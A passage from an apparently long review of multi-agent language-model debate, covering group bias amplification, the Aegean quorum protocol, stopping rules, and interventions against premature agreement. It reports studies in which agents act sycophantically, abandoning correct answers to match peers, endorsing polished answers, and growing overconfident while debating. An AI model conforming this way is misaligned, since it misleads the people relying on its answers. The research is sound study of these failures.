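The preprint *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) checks this shortcut. For 64 memories, it compares Phi-4's table with 1,000 answers the model generated normally. Four of the 64 comparisons differed significantly, when about three would be expected to by chance. In three further tests, live groups also chose each word about as often as simulated groups did. The shortcut works because the model must give its word before its reasons. A model that reasoned first might follow a different policy.

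Flint and colleagues studied Phi-4, GPT-4o, QwQ-32B and Llama 3.1 70B on 11 pairs of words, many of them linked to social biases. They found that a group can change its members' bias in three ways:

- Amplification occurs when agents slightly prefer a word and the group chooses it much more often. GPT-4o and Llama groups did this with "Mexican" over "American".
- Creation occurs when agents have no initial preference but the group does. Single GPT-4o agents were neutral between "White" and "African", while groups favoured "African".
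- Reversal occurs when the group favours the word that its members initially disfavour. A single Llama agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more favoured "gay".

Okawa's rule with a fixed *h* can produce amplification but not the other two, except by chance in small groups. In the naming game, an agent's preference depends on its history, so the bias changes as the group interacts. The bias also differs between models. Groups of QwQ and Phi-4 tended to settle on "her", while GPT-4o and Llama groups tended to settle on "his", although individual agents from all four started with nearly the same preferences.

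Group size then determines how reliably the favoured word wins. For GPT-4o choosing between "White" and "African", the results were:

| Agents in the group | Groups that settled on "African" |
|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9% |
| 10 | 72.0% |
| 100 | 98.1% |
| 1,000 | 100% |

One or two lucky matches can decide the outcome in a group of three, but in a group of 1,000, chance events in different pairs largely cancel out and the bias in the policy determines the result. Flint and colleagues call the word this bias favours "strong" and the other "weak". Above a certain size, every simulated group that reaches consensus chooses the strong word. That size is two agents for Llama choosing between "short" and "tall", but around 10,000 for QwQ choosing between "Black" and "White".

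A developer who tests five agents may therefore see the group pick either word and conclude that the outcome is fair, even though a deployment with thousands of the same agents would pick the same word every time. Larger groups also behave differently in the naming game than in the game of agreeing on a number, where they reached agreement less often. In the naming game, agents meet one partner at a time and can keep adjusting for up to 1,000 population rounds.

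### Groups that stay mixed

The only large groups that never converged were a few Llama groups choosing between "old" and "young" or between "less" and "more". Some small QwQ groups also failed to agree on "husband" or "wife", but large QwQ groups always agreed.

To explain this, Flint and colleagues wrote equations for an infinitely large group and used them to check whether unanimity would last. If every agent remembers only "less" and a few then say "more", unanimity is stable when the number saying "more" shrinks and unstable when it grows. For "less" and "more", unanimity on either word is unstable, so the group drifts away from both and stays mixed. For "old" and "young", unanimity is unstable on one word and borderline on the other.

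This deadlock differs from the one in honeybee models, where an evenly split swarm needs a stronger push toward either option. In these Llama groups, agents sometimes try the other word even after a run of successful matches, which moves the group away from consensus on either word. More pressure to end the split would not help unless it also made agents stick with a word once everyone was using it.

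### Comparison with honeybees

Near an even split, a small lead grows in the honeybee model once stop signals are stronger than the threshold σ*, and in Okawa's rule for debate once λ*z*/*T* is above 1. In both models, the even split then becomes unstable and two opposite majorities become stable.

Crossing the threshold helps a swarm stuck between two equally good nest sites, because it needs to pick one and either will do. In a debate, the same effect can turn a weak bias into the final answer. If agents choose A 52.5% of the time, that is almost no evidence that A is better, yet crossing the threshold makes them nearly unanimous.

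The two groups also cross the threshold differently. Direct switching leaves a swarm deadlocked, but it can break a tie among language models because they may react more than proportionally to a majority. With no bias and λ*z*/*T* = 2, a 60–40 split for A makes each agent choose A 69% of the time. With λ*z*/*T* = 1, the figure is almost exactly 60%, so a small lead stays the same on average. This resembles the theoretical debate of Choi and colleagues, in which the agents' average belief stays the same. A group with λ*z*/*T* well above 1 doesn't need stop signals to break a tie between two answers, and more pressure to agree would only make early errors harder to reverse.

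The experiments make runaway agreement more likely than it may be in ordinary debates, partly because the simple tasks in all of them required agents to pick one of the options. An agent with no opinion therefore still added a vote to one side, whereas a scout bee without a site adds support to neither.

Agents in De Marzo and colleagues' groups also could not see even their own previous answer, so they could not decide to stand by it. They ran with reasoning switched off or set to a minimum. In an ordinary debate, an agent can reread its first answer and the reasons for it, although some models still give in easily.

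The most important limit is that most of these tasks have no correct answer. Okawa's full equation splits *h* into a pull towards the correct answer and a pull from bias, and debate amplifies whichever is stronger. A group, particularly a large one, could therefore benefit from being above the threshold if its agents lean slightly towards the correct answer. Something like this may have happened in the debates that Li and colleagues studied, where small models turned wrong majorities into correct ones more often than the reverse. But the simple form of the rule treats *h* as fixed, whereas a good argument can change which answer an agent favours.

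Flint and colleagues tested a version of the naming game in which agents gave each other short reasons for their choices. Groups still developed biases that their members lacked, and these biases still grew stronger with group size. But neither "tall" nor "short" is a correct answer, so the test doesn't show whether a sound argument would stop a group from drifting towards a wrong one.

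## A quorum rule for language models: the Aegean protocol

A weak early lead can grow into near-unanimity, so a program that runs a debate needs a way to tell when agreement is firm enough to act on. Ruan and colleagues posed this problem in December 2025 using three agents whose answers change from 17, 17 and 13 to 13, 17 and 13 (13 is correct). Their protocol, Aegean, accepts an answer only after enough agents have given it for several rounds in a row.

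### Why Paxos and Raft do not fit

Paxos and Raft, the best-known protocols for making machines agree, let several servers keep identical copies of a database even if some crash. A value becomes final once a majority of servers has accepted it. Any two majorities of the same group overlap in at least one server, so every later majority includes a server that accepted the value.

This works because a server that has accepted a value keeps it. Agents in a debate keep revising their answers, so a majority in one round may be gone in the next. Paxos and Raft also allow any proposed value to win. That is fine for a database, which only needs its copies to match, but a debate should find the correct answer.

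### The protocol step by step

Aegean keeps Raft's leader and its majorities but changes what makes a decision final:

1. The agents elect a leader from among themselves, and the leader sends everyone the question.
2. Each agent answers alone and sends the leader its answer and reasoning.
3. When a majority has replied, the leader sends the collected replies to every agent.
4. Each agent revises its answer after reading them, and the leader again waits for a majority.
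5. The leader checks whether at least α agents gave the same answer, and whether that answer has had this much support for β rounds in a row. If so, the leader outputs it. If not, the group returns to step 3.

The number α is the quorum. The number β is the stability horizon, which is how long agreement must last before it counts. Ruan and colleagues normally used three agents, with α = 2, β = 2 and a limit of five rounds. If the second agent eventually accepts 13 too, the example runs like this:

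| Round | Answers | Answer with a quorum | Rounds in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17, 17, 13 | 17 | 1 |
| 2 | 13, 17, 13 | 13 | 1 |
| 3 | 13, 13, 13 | 13 | 2, so the leader outputs 13 |

With β = 1, the leader would have output 17 after round 1.

If the leader crashes, the agents elect a new one, which asks a majority of them for the latest replies they received and continues from there. Any two majorities share at least one agent, so the group doesn't lose the answers behind any earlier output.

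Aegean also cancels agents that are still writing when their answers can no longer affect the round. This can save a lot of time. On problems from AIME, a US mathematics competition, the fastest of three models took 5.8 seconds per round, the middle one 29.4 and the slowest 370.6. If the first two replies agree, the leader can move on after about 30 seconds instead of more than six minutes. Developers can't get the same benefit by dropping one slow model, because the slowest model changes from round to round.

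But a slow agent may be the one with the right answer. If the two answers of 17 arrive first, the leader can send out only those, and the other agents never read the argument for 13. Ruan and colleagues don't report how often cancellation excludes a correct minority answer.

### What the guarantees assume

Ruan and colleagues prove that Aegean eventually outputs an answer, and that a later output is never worse than an earlier one. They also prove that every output is at least as good as the best initial answer within some majority of the agents.

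With three agents, that last guarantee only ensures an output at least as good as the second-best initial answer, because the least capable majority consists of the two agents with the worst answers. In the example, the two agents that answered 17 are a majority and 17 is their best answer, so Aegean could output 17 without breaking the guarantee.

The proofs of quality also rest on the assumption that when an agent reads several solutions, with their reasoning, it will produce one at least as good as the best of them. Ruan and colleagues call this reasoning refinement. If it always held, every agent that read a correct solution would give a correct one in the next round. The answers 17, 17 and 13 would become 13, 13 and 13 once every agent had read the third agent's reasoning. But in the example that motivates the protocol, the second agent stays at 17, which violates the protocol's main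 assumption.

To test the assumption, Ruan and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B the answers and reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model:

| Test | Llama alone | Llama after reading DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 88% | 96% | 98% |
| MMLU | 43% | 79% | 62% |
| AIME | 3% | 54.4% | 70% |

They consider the assumption well supported. Llama improved greatly, and DeepSeek-R1 barely changed when it read Llama's weaker reasoning. But on AIME, Llama still scored almost 16 points below the answers it was shown. Averages can also hide losses. Llama changed 64 of its 100 MMLU answers for a net gain of 36, so it may have abandoned as many as 14 correct ones.

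The assumption fails whenever an agent drops a correct answer after reading wrong ones, as agents often did in the debates studied by Bertalanič and Fortuna and by Wynn and colleagues. In the experiment by Hao and colleagues, agents adopted correct answers somewhat more readily than they gave them up, so the assumption may hold on average, but a proof that quality never falls requires it to hold every time.

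The proof that Aegean always finishes also has a gap. It shows that the leader can output something after two rounds of revision, but it leaves out the conditions that α and β add. A group that alternates between A A B and A B B has a quorum in every round, but never for the same answer twice in a row. In practice the five-round limit ends such a debate, much as the 50-round limit ended most failed games of agreeing on a number.

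### Speed and accuracy in tests

Ruan and colleagues compared Aegean with a standard debate that waits for every agent in each round and takes a majority vote at the end. With GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 as the agents, the average times per problem were:

| Test | Standard debate | Aegean |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 49.2 s | 8.0 s |
| MMLU | 57.2 s | 13.8 s |
| AIME | 72.5 s | 26.4 s |
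| Olympiad mathematics | 543.6 s | 198.8 s |

These are speed-ups of 2.7 to 6.2 times. Ruan and colleagues emphasise a range of 1.2 to 20 times, which comes from small open models on their own hardware. The 20-fold speed-up is for AIME problems under the heaviest load, when requests were piling up behind slow agents, compared with a debate limited to six rounds. The 1.2-fold speed-up is for olympiad problems, compared with a debate limited to four rounds.

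Aegean's accuracy stayed within 2.5 percentage points of the standard debate's. Aegean scored 97% against 98% on GSM8K, 47% against 49.5% on the olympiad problems, and 60% on AIME, the same as the standard debate. Both beat the best single model, which scored 93% on GSM8K, 18% on the olympiad problems and 46.7% on AIME. But Ruan and colleagues left out the alternative that needs the least compute, a majority vote on the agents' first answers, so the gain may not have required any debate.

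Some of the accuracy figures are hard to reconcile. The mixed groups scored 60% on AIME, while five copies of Qwen3-8B scored 95.8% in a separate test of group size. The two tests may have used different problems or scoring, so the time savings are more trustworthy than the exact accuracy levels.

### Varying the horizon and the quorum

On GSM8K, with three agents and a quorum of two, adding one round of confirmation raised accuracy from 85% at a horizon (β) of one round to about 98% at two. Horizons of three and four rounds also gave about 98%, apparently because the wrong answers that survived a second round also survived a fourth. The average time rose from 4.8 seconds at β = 1 to 9.7 seconds at β = 4.

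The 85% is surprisingly low, given that the best single model scored 93% in the main comparison. This is possibly because β = 1 favours the two fastest agents to agree, which may be the weakest. If so, the horizon would partly be correcting errors caused by not waiting for every agent. GSM8K is the easiest of the four tests, and Ruan and colleagues didn't vary the horizon on the others.

Ruan and colleagues varied the quorum on the olympiad problems, with five open models. A quorum of one took 17 seconds and solved almost nothing. Accuracy rose to about 43% at a quorum of three and stayed there at four and five, although a quorum of five took 26% longer than three. They suggest raising α where accuracy is critical, but this test gives no reason to go beyond a majority. Larger quorums may not have helped because the models had read one another's answers and so no longer judged independently.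 Among ants, a higher quorum improves accuracy only if the scouts judge sites independently. Or the five models may rarely have agreed on such hard problems before the rounds ran out.

### Stable agreement on a wrong answer

If the first agent in the example had kept 17 for one more round, Aegean would have output 17. A stability horizon filters out agreement that would have broken up anyway. It doesn't help when conformity strengthens a wrong majority each round, because the wrong answer then lasts through any horizon.

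Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *From Debate to Decision*, measured how often debates end this way. Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 32B debated 4,158 MMLU-Pro questions for four rounds. They disagreed at first on 1,963 questions, and 469 of those debates (23.9%) ended with all three agreeing on a wrong answer. The share was 12.1% in mathematics and 34.8% in law. When the agents had agreed from the start, only about 5% of debates ended in unanimous error. The rates differ partly because agents disagree more on hard questions, but a program that checks only the final answers can't distinguish agreement reached through debate from agreement that was there at the start.

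Waiting longer can help only if the agents can find the mistake. In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025), which used logic puzzles, a group's accuracy before a debate was the strongest predictor of its accuracy afterward.

Wang and colleagues propose using the agents' confidence as well as their agreement to decide whether to trust an answer. Each agent gives every option a probability, and a program averages them across agents. The program uses questions with known answers to find a cut-off that the correct option clears about 95% of the time. For a new question, it acts if only one option clears the cut-off and otherwise passes the question to a person. On engineering questions the final cut-off was 0.5%, so even if all three agents chose A, an average probability of 1% for B was enough to call in a person.

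This flagged 81.9% of the unanimous wrong answers, but also 31.9% of the unanimous correct ones. Because correct answers were far more common, a person would have reviewed more than two correct answers for every error caught. About 4% of the unanimous answers the program didn't flag were wrong, compared with 15% of all unanimous answers. In law, it flagged nearly every answer, right or wrong. A simpler rule, which flags any answer with an average probability below 95%, did about as well, catching 79.4% of the wrong answers and 26.8% of the correct ones.

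### Other rules for stopping a debate

Most debate programs run for a fixed number of rounds, though Ruan and colleagues' groups needed an average of 2.0 to 4.1 rounds, depending on the test. Several other research teams have tried to set the limit according to how the debate goes.

*Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection* (Hu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) uses a rule close to a stability horizon. Seven copies of a model judge a set of questions, and a program tracks how many of the seven are correct on each. The program stops the debate when the overall distribution of these counts has barely changed for two rounds. With Gemini 2.0 Flash and several small models, debates stopped after two to eight of a possible ten rounds, and stopping early lowered accuracy by at most about one point. But the rule needs the correct answers to a whole set of questions, so a developer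 can use it to choose a round limit for a type of task, not to decide when to stop a single new debate. The counts also tended towards zero or seven, which means that many groups had settled firmly on the wrong judgement.

In *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, Morandi (2026) tested stronger models: GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. After each round, a judge model scores the agents' agreement from 0 to 1. A program then calculates the ratio of how common that score was in earlier debates that ended correctly to how common it was in those that ended wrongly. It multiplies these ratios across rounds and stops the debate when the resulting odds reach 19 to 1 in either direction, or after eight rounds. For example, two scores that are each five times as common in correct debates as in wrong ones give odds of 25 to 1, which is enough to stop.

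| Rule | GSM8K accuracy | Model calls | MMLU accuracy | Model calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote after one round | 99.0% | 3 | 94.4% | 3 |
| Five fixed rounds | 99.0% | 15 | 93.8% | 15 |
| Adaptive stopping | 97.0% | 4.1 | 94.2% | 32 |

On GSM8K the adaptive rule nearly always stopped after one round. On MMLU it ran to the eight-round limit on 99.5% of questions, because the judge's scores averaged 0.93 in correct debates and 0.95 in wrong ones. Agreement carried no information about correctness, so the odds almost never moved far enough to end the debate. The GSM8K result may be fragile too, because Morandi set the odds from only 40 problems, and models this accurate would get perhaps one of those wrong.

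None of the accuracy differences in the table is large enough to rule out chance. A single vote, the rule that needs the least computation, did as well as the others, which makes the savings from adaptive stopping less impressive. But these models were already close to the maximum score, so debate had little room to help. Harder questions might give a different result.

The newest comparison, *Stance Entropy and Judge Evaluation in Multi-Agent Debates* (Bilgin, Sami and Licato, 2026), applied several stopping rules to the same debates, mostly between small models. Stopping at the first majority, which is like setting β = 1, did best overall on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that take several steps of reasoning. Requiring unanimity did best for some groups of five on MMLU. All the agents finished each round before the program counted their answers, and stopping early caused no loss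 like the 13 points in Ruan and colleagues' test. This fits the idea that part of that loss came from counting before every agent had finished the round. On questions about legal contracts, a single GPT-5-mini agent scored 83.4%, while three debating each other scored 80.6% at best.

Bilgin and colleagues also introduce a rule based on entropy, a measure of how spread out the answers are:

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

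where *p*ᵢ is the share of agents that choose option *i*. The debate stops when *H* falls below a limit that rises with the number of agents. With four options, the limit is about 0.69 for three agents and 1.25 for seven. A 2–1 split has an entropy of 0.92, so three agents must be unanimous. Among seven agents, a 4–3 split (0.99) ends the debate but a 4–2–1 split (1.38) doesn't, although the leading answer has the same support and a bigger lead. The rule scored highest for most groups of seven on MMLU-Pro. Each test had only 100 questions, so small differences between rules mean little.

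A program that decides when to stop a debate must also choose an answer. *Meta-Moderator* (2026) treats these as separate decisions and trains a moderator model to make both. With Llama-3.1-8B agents, this moderator scored 3.6 to 6.4 points higher on five tests than a version that chose only when to stop and left the answer to a majority vote. It also scored 2 to 10 points higher than a version that always ran three rounds, so both decisions contributed to the improvement.

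### Voting or consensus, by type of task

Aegean is a kind of consensus rule. Kaesberg and colleagues recommend such rules for questions of knowledge and voting for questions of reasoning. In their tests with Llama 3 8B, consensus was 2.8 points better on average on three knowledge tests, and voting 13.2 points better on three reasoning tests. Their results with the 70B version give a different picture:

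| Test | 8B: voting | 8B: consensus | 70B: voting | 70B: consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 51.7 | 54.0 | 73.8 | 72.7 |
| MMLU-Pro | 31.1 | 36.0 | 54.6 | 57.2 |
| GPQA | 29.7 | 31.0 | 44.6 | 45.2 |
| SQuAD 2.0 (reading comprehension) | 56.7 | 43.6 | 69.9 | 56.4 |
| StrategyQA | 58.6 | 58.4 | 80.5 | 79.5 |
| MuSR (murder mysteries) | 54.8 | 28.4 | 59.6 | 60.9 |

The first three rows are the knowledge tests. The largest gap, on MuSR, disappears with the bigger model. Kaesberg and colleagues explain that the 8B model had failed to follow the prompt under the consensus rules, so the gap is little evidence about reasoning. StrategyQA shows almost no difference at either size. Voting does consistently better only on SQuAD 2.0, and even there consensus did better on questions that the text doesn't answer. The type of task is therefore a weak guide to which rule to use.

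The voting and consensus groups also differed in more than their decision rule. The voting groups had to talk for three rounds before they voted, while 80% of the MMLU debates under majority consensus ended in the first round. The agents spoke in turn, and each said whether it agreed with the previous message, so later speakers could approve the first answer without working out their own. When Kaesberg and colleagues made every agent draft an answer before reading any others, as Aegean does in its second step, accuracy on StrategyQA rose by an average of 3.3 points.

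## Interventions that preserve disagreement

Drafting answers separately keeps agents independent only until round 2. Researchers have tried to keep disagreement from vanishing too quickly after that by telling agents to be less agreeable, rewriting the question, hiding who gave which answer, and assigning one agent to object. Mixing models or sampling temperatures can also help. Retrieval gives agents evidence to check claims against.

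*Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (2026) explains why discussion helps some groups and hurts others in terms of how accurate an agent is alone and how often agents withhold dissent. Without a better model, developers can still try to get agents to withhold dissent less often.

### From troublemaker to peacemaker

*Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (Yao, Shang and colleagues, 2025) defines sycophancy between agents as excessive agreement, in which an agent puts harmony ahead of its job in the debate. A sycophantic debater gives up a correct answer to match a wrong one, while a sycophantic judge endorses an answer because it sounds polished or confident.

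They controlled agreeableness with eight versions of an agent's standing instructions. Level 1, the "troublemaker", tells the agent to put accuracy first even if that means disagreeing. Level 8, the "peacemaker", makes pleasing the other agents its main goal. The agents ran on Qwen3-32B or Llama 3.3 70B and debated for five rounds. Yao and colleagues used three measures:

- The disagreement collapse rate covers debates that start with a disagreement in which at least one agent is right. It is the share that don't end with every agent right.
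- The negative agreement rate is how often an agent abandons a correct answer during a disagreement.
- The sycophancy score is GPT-5-mini's rating, from 0 to 100, of how far an agent echoed others without reasoning of its own.

The first measure, the collapse rate, counts both premature convergence and deadlock, so it can't show whether an intervention has replaced one with the other. Suppose three agents start at A, A, B and A is correct. The measure counts it as collapse if they converge on the wrong answer (B, B, B), and also if they stay split (A, A, B), even though a majority vote would then give the right answer.

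The sycophancy score and the negative agreement rate were closely correlated (0.90, where 1 is a perfect correlation). Some of this correlation comes from the scoring method, because GPT-5-mini scored sycophancy by checking whether agents changed their answers to match others, which is usually how an agent abandons a correct answer.

For pairs of agents without a judge, Yao and colleagues tried every combination of the eight levels and no instruction at all. These are the results on the 1,221 questions of CommonsenseQA:

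| Pair | Combinations | No instruction | Worst combination | Best combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two Qwen | 45 | 83.6% | 82.0% | 83.9% |
| Qwen and Llama | 81 | 81.0% | 79.0% | 82.1% |

The Qwen pair did worst when both agents were peacemakers. The best combination answered only three more questions correctly than two agents with no instruction, and one of 45 combinations could easily do that by chance. A single Qwen agent scored 85.5%, higher than any combination in the table. Agreeableness mattered more on MMLU-Pro, where the best and worst combinations for Qwen and Llama were 5.9 points apart.

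Yao and colleagues recommend mixing peacemakers and troublemakers. A mixture did best in groups of two Qwen agents and one Llama agent, but the pair of one Qwen and one Llama agent did best when both were troublemakers. There is fairly consistent evidence that very agreeable groups do worse. The claim that some agreeableness helps is based on picking the highest of many similar scores, and would be more convincing if the same mixture also scored highest on new questions.

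The experiment also can't show whether too many dissenters cause stalemate. Level 1 agents are instructed to be accurate, not to object, so two of them can agree immediately. Du and colleagues found, though, that agents debated for longer when they were more stubborn. Adding a judge, which rules out a stalemate, raised the score of two Qwen agents on MMLU-Pro from 66.6% to 71.1%. Making the judge more or less agreeable had little effect.

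### When sycophancy makes debates longer

Pitre, Ramakrishnan and Wang (2025) found in *CONSENSAGENT* that agreeable agents can prolong a debate. In their example, Kristin and her son Justin visit her mother, Carol, and the agents must work out how Carol is related to Justin. One agent answers "grandmother" and the other "mother". Each then adopts the other's answer, so they still disagree.

A simple calculation shows how one habit can feed both failures. Suppose two agents disagree, and each independently adopts the other's answer with the same probability:

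| Chance that each agent gives way | They agree | They swap answers | Both keep their answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 1% | 81% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| 90% | 18% | 81% | 1% |

Very agreeable agents reach agreement no faster than very stubborn ones. They keep switching to each other's answers, whereas stubborn agents stay split. When agreeable agents do agree, it may be because the agent with the right answer gave in. Having agents answer one at a time would prevent them from swapping answers.

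In debates between GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, 21% to 42% of interactions were sycophantic, depending on the test. Most were copying, which usually ended the debate quickly on a wrong answer, and only 10% to 15% were swaps. Tests with more sycophancy did not have longer debates overall. KITAB, which tests finding items that meet several conditions, had the least sycophancy and tied for the longest debates, at 3.3 rounds. Pitre and colleagues also blame ambiguous and misunderstood questions for many failures to agree. Sycophancy therefore contributes to both wrong agreement and long debates, but probably more to wrong agreement.

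Their system, ConsensAgent, works as follows:

1. The agents answer, explain their reasoning, state their confidence, and debate.
2. A program looks for three warning signs: most agents repeat their answers without agreeing, agents swap answers, or an agent copies another's answer with a very similar explanation.
3. If it finds one, a specially trained GPT-4o rewrites the question, and the agents continue with the new version. This can happen even after they have agreed.
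4. If they still disagree after five rounds, a formula picks an answer based on its support, the agents' confidence and how consistently they gave it.

To train the rewriter, Pitre and colleagues gave GPT-4o past debates and the correct answers, and had it identify problems with each question and write better versions. They kept the versions that worked best across several models. During testing, the rewriter receives only the original question, so it can't address what the agents disagree about. Its versions average 100 words, compared with 30 for the originals. In an ethics question about putting metal pieces into a washing machine, the rewriter added a question about whether the agents had considered the damage to the machine. A hint like that can improve the answer without improving the debate.

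The table compares ConsensAgent, running on Llama 3, Mistral and GPT-4o, with GPT-4o revising several answers and voting on them, and with ReConcile, an earlier debate method:

| Test | GPT-4o, revision and vote | ReConcile | ConsensAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| KITAB | 63% | 66% | 80% |
| CLUTRR (family relationships) | 50% | 49% | 62% |
| HotpotQA | 64% | 56% | 60% |
| Ethics | 68% | 72% | 78% |
| GSM8K | 92% | 93% | 96% |
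| TriviaQA | 57% | 65% | 77% |

ConsensAgent scored lower than GPT-4o on HotpotQA, although Pitre and colleagues write that it beat every baseline. Each test had only 100 questions, so the smaller gaps may be chance. Without the question rewriter, ConsensAgent's accuracy fell from 80% to 63% on KITAB and from 77% to 43% on TriviaQA. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from rewriting the questions, which might help a single agent just as much.

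ConsensAgent reduced sycophancy by 7% to 30% but did not shorten debates on average. Counting rounds both before and after the rewrite, it took more rounds than ordinary debate on five of the six tests, perhaps because it reopens some debates that had already ended.

### Different starting answers and stated confidence

Making agents less agreeable will not help if they all start with the same wrong answer. In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore had a model answer each question ten times and started the debate with the five responses that included the most distinct answers. If the ten answers are A seven times, B twice and C once, five picked at random will probably be mostly A and may leave out C. Their method takes one of each before filling the last two places. This gives C a chance if it is right, but weakens a correct majority if the right answer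 is A.

Zhu and colleagues also trained agents to state their confidence from 0 to 10 and to use one another's ratings. The training rewarded high confidence in correct answers and low confidence in wrong ones.

The reason this could help follows from the model in *Debate or Vote*, where belief in the correct answer stays the same on average because every answer counts equally. Suppose 60% of agents are right, and their answers count in proportion to their confidence. If correct answers have an average weight of 0.8 and wrong ones 0.5, the correct answer receives

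(0.6 × 0.8) / (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.5) = 71%

of the total weight, so belief in it tends to rise. If the wrong answers are the more confident ones and the weights are reversed, its share drops to 48%, and debate makes the group worse.

Each group had five copies of one model, and the figures are percentages of correct answers:

| Model and test | Ordinary debate | Vote | Diverse start | Trained confidence | Both |
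|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K | 84.7 | 90.8 | 92.0 | 91.0 | 93.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, CommonsenseQA | 72.7 | 80.8 | 83.6 | 81.0 | 82.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU | 72.7 | 76.4 | 74.3 | 76.9 | 76.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GPQA | 33.9 | 33.5 | 33.4 | 35.0 | 36.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 85.0 | 87.0 | 86.3 | 88.2 | 89.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, CommonsenseQA | 68.8 | 71.8 | 72.1 | 73.4 | 75.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU | 68.0 | 71.1 | 68.7 | 72.0 | 71.3 |
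| Llama-3.1-8B, GPQA | 31.6 | 29.0 | 32.1 | 35.2 | 35.2 |

Debate with only a diverse start did worse than voting in four of these eight rows. In ordinary debates, the number of distinct starting answers was barely related to how much debate helped, with correlations of 0.07 for Qwen and 0.02 for Llama. The two methods together beat voting in all 16 of Zhu and colleagues' comparisons, by 0.2 to 7.1 points. But the voters were untrained, so a vote among the trained agents would be needed to show how much of the gain came from the debate.

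Without such training, stated confidence can be misleading. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) asked debaters to estimate their chance of winning. In debates between different models, the average estimate rose from 73% to 83%, although the two sides' chances can't add up to more than 100%. When models were told the odds were even, their estimates still rose from 50% to 57%. The study measured confidence in winning rather than confidence in an answer. If agents also become more confident in wrong answers as they argue, confidence ratings from later rounds will be less useful than those from round 1.

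By contrast, *The Value of Variance* (Tang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) describes a training method that discourages disagreement. It rewards agents for correct group answers but penalises answer flips, disagreement and uncertain final votes. The disagreement penalty is the share of pairs of agents with different answers, averaged over all rounds, including the first. A 3–2 split has six differing pairs out of ten, so it scores 0.6 for that round. A group that starts split and then finds the right answer therefore earns less than one that was right and unanimous from the start.

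This should reduce oscillation and deadlock, but it discourages the variety that Zhu and colleagues tried to add. Only the reward for correct answers stops the agents from learning to agree on any answer, right or wrong. With five agents, accuracy rose from 68.4% to 92.3% on GSM8K and from 71.8% to 88.7% on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. The GSM8K baseline is surprisingly low, since a single untrained Qwen2.5-7B agent scored 90.8% in Zhu and colleagues' experiment. Tang and colleagues found that removing any one of the three penalties reduced accuracy. They did not report training with only the reward for correct answers, which would show how much the penalties contribute together.

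### Hiding who said what

In a standard debate, the prompt tells an agent which answer is its own and which came from others. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *When Identity Skews Debate*, removed those labels and put the answers in random order. In their main experiment, five copies of a model debated and each saw one peer's answer. When an agent and its peer disagreed, the agent's next answer matched one of theirs this often on medical questions from MMLU:

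| Model | Peer's answer, labelled | Own answer, labelled | Peer's answer, unlabelled | Own answer, unlabelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 80% | 19% | 51% | 49% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71% | 27% | 50% | 47% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 62% | 38% | 51% | 47% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54% | 39% | 39% | 55% |
| Mistral-7B | 40% | 49% | 41% | 48% |

Copies of the same model should, on average, favour neither their own answers nor their peers', because each agent's own answer is a peer's answer to the others. The labels therefore explain most of the preference for peers in the first three models. Across four tests, labels shifted agents towards their peers in 18 of 20 cases.

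For Qwen2.5-32B on these questions, removing the labels cut switches from right to wrong by 64% and switches from wrong to right by only 15%. It could also make two such agents less likely to swap answers when they disagree. If each decided independently whether to switch, they would swap about 64% of the time with labels and 26% without.

Hiding the labels removes useful information when some agents are more reliable than others. Choi and colleagues looked for this problem by giving some agents the role of a doctor. Hiding the labels reduced agreement with the doctor by a third, but it did the same for a general assistant. The two roles were about equally accurate, so the experiment could not test whether agents ignore a real expert when labels are hidden.

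Labels mattered less when Qwen2.5-7B faced four disagreeing peers instead of one. Hiding the labels also does not remove the effect of unanimity that Kumarappan and Mujoo measured.

### Devil's advocates

A devil's advocate argues against the leading answer whether or not it believes the objection. *Should we be going MAD?* (2023) gives the prompts for one such debate, in which an "angel" answers first, a "devil" is told to disagree, and a moderator decides whether to continue. The devil would object to a correct answer as readily as to a wrong one, so its disagreement is not evidence that the answer is wrong. It can help only if its arguments expose a mistake and the other agents can tell good objections from bad ones. A honeybee's stop signal, by contrast, is some evidence against a site, because it comes from a scout that has inspected a rival one.

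*Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) reports that people often argue superficially when they have to defend a view they don't hold. It also describes an experiment by Chiang and colleagues in which a language model played devil's advocate to groups of people. The groups examined the information more carefully, and under some conditions they made better decisions.

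Telling a language model to disagree may change what it writes more than what it or the other agents conclude. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) had groups of two or three agents, including GPT-5.6 models, debate 50 opinion questions. Each turn came with a friendly, neutral or hostile instruction. Agents strongly agreed with the previous speaker in 71% to 96% of friendly turns, depending on the group, but in 10% to 19% of hostile ones. Yet 92% to 97% of agents' final choices matched their first ones.

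These questions have no correct answers, so keeping an opinion is not a mistake. Qian also mixed the three instructions within each debate, so the last figure does not isolate the effect of hostility. Still, a developer who sees lively disagreement in a transcript can't assume that the agents are reconsidering their opinions.

### A safety lead instead of mutual critique

An objection also has no effect if nobody acts on it. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, studied this in teams of Claude agents made up of one manager and eight programmers. In one task, the team wrote a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases while keeping the average cost to $1,000 per patient.

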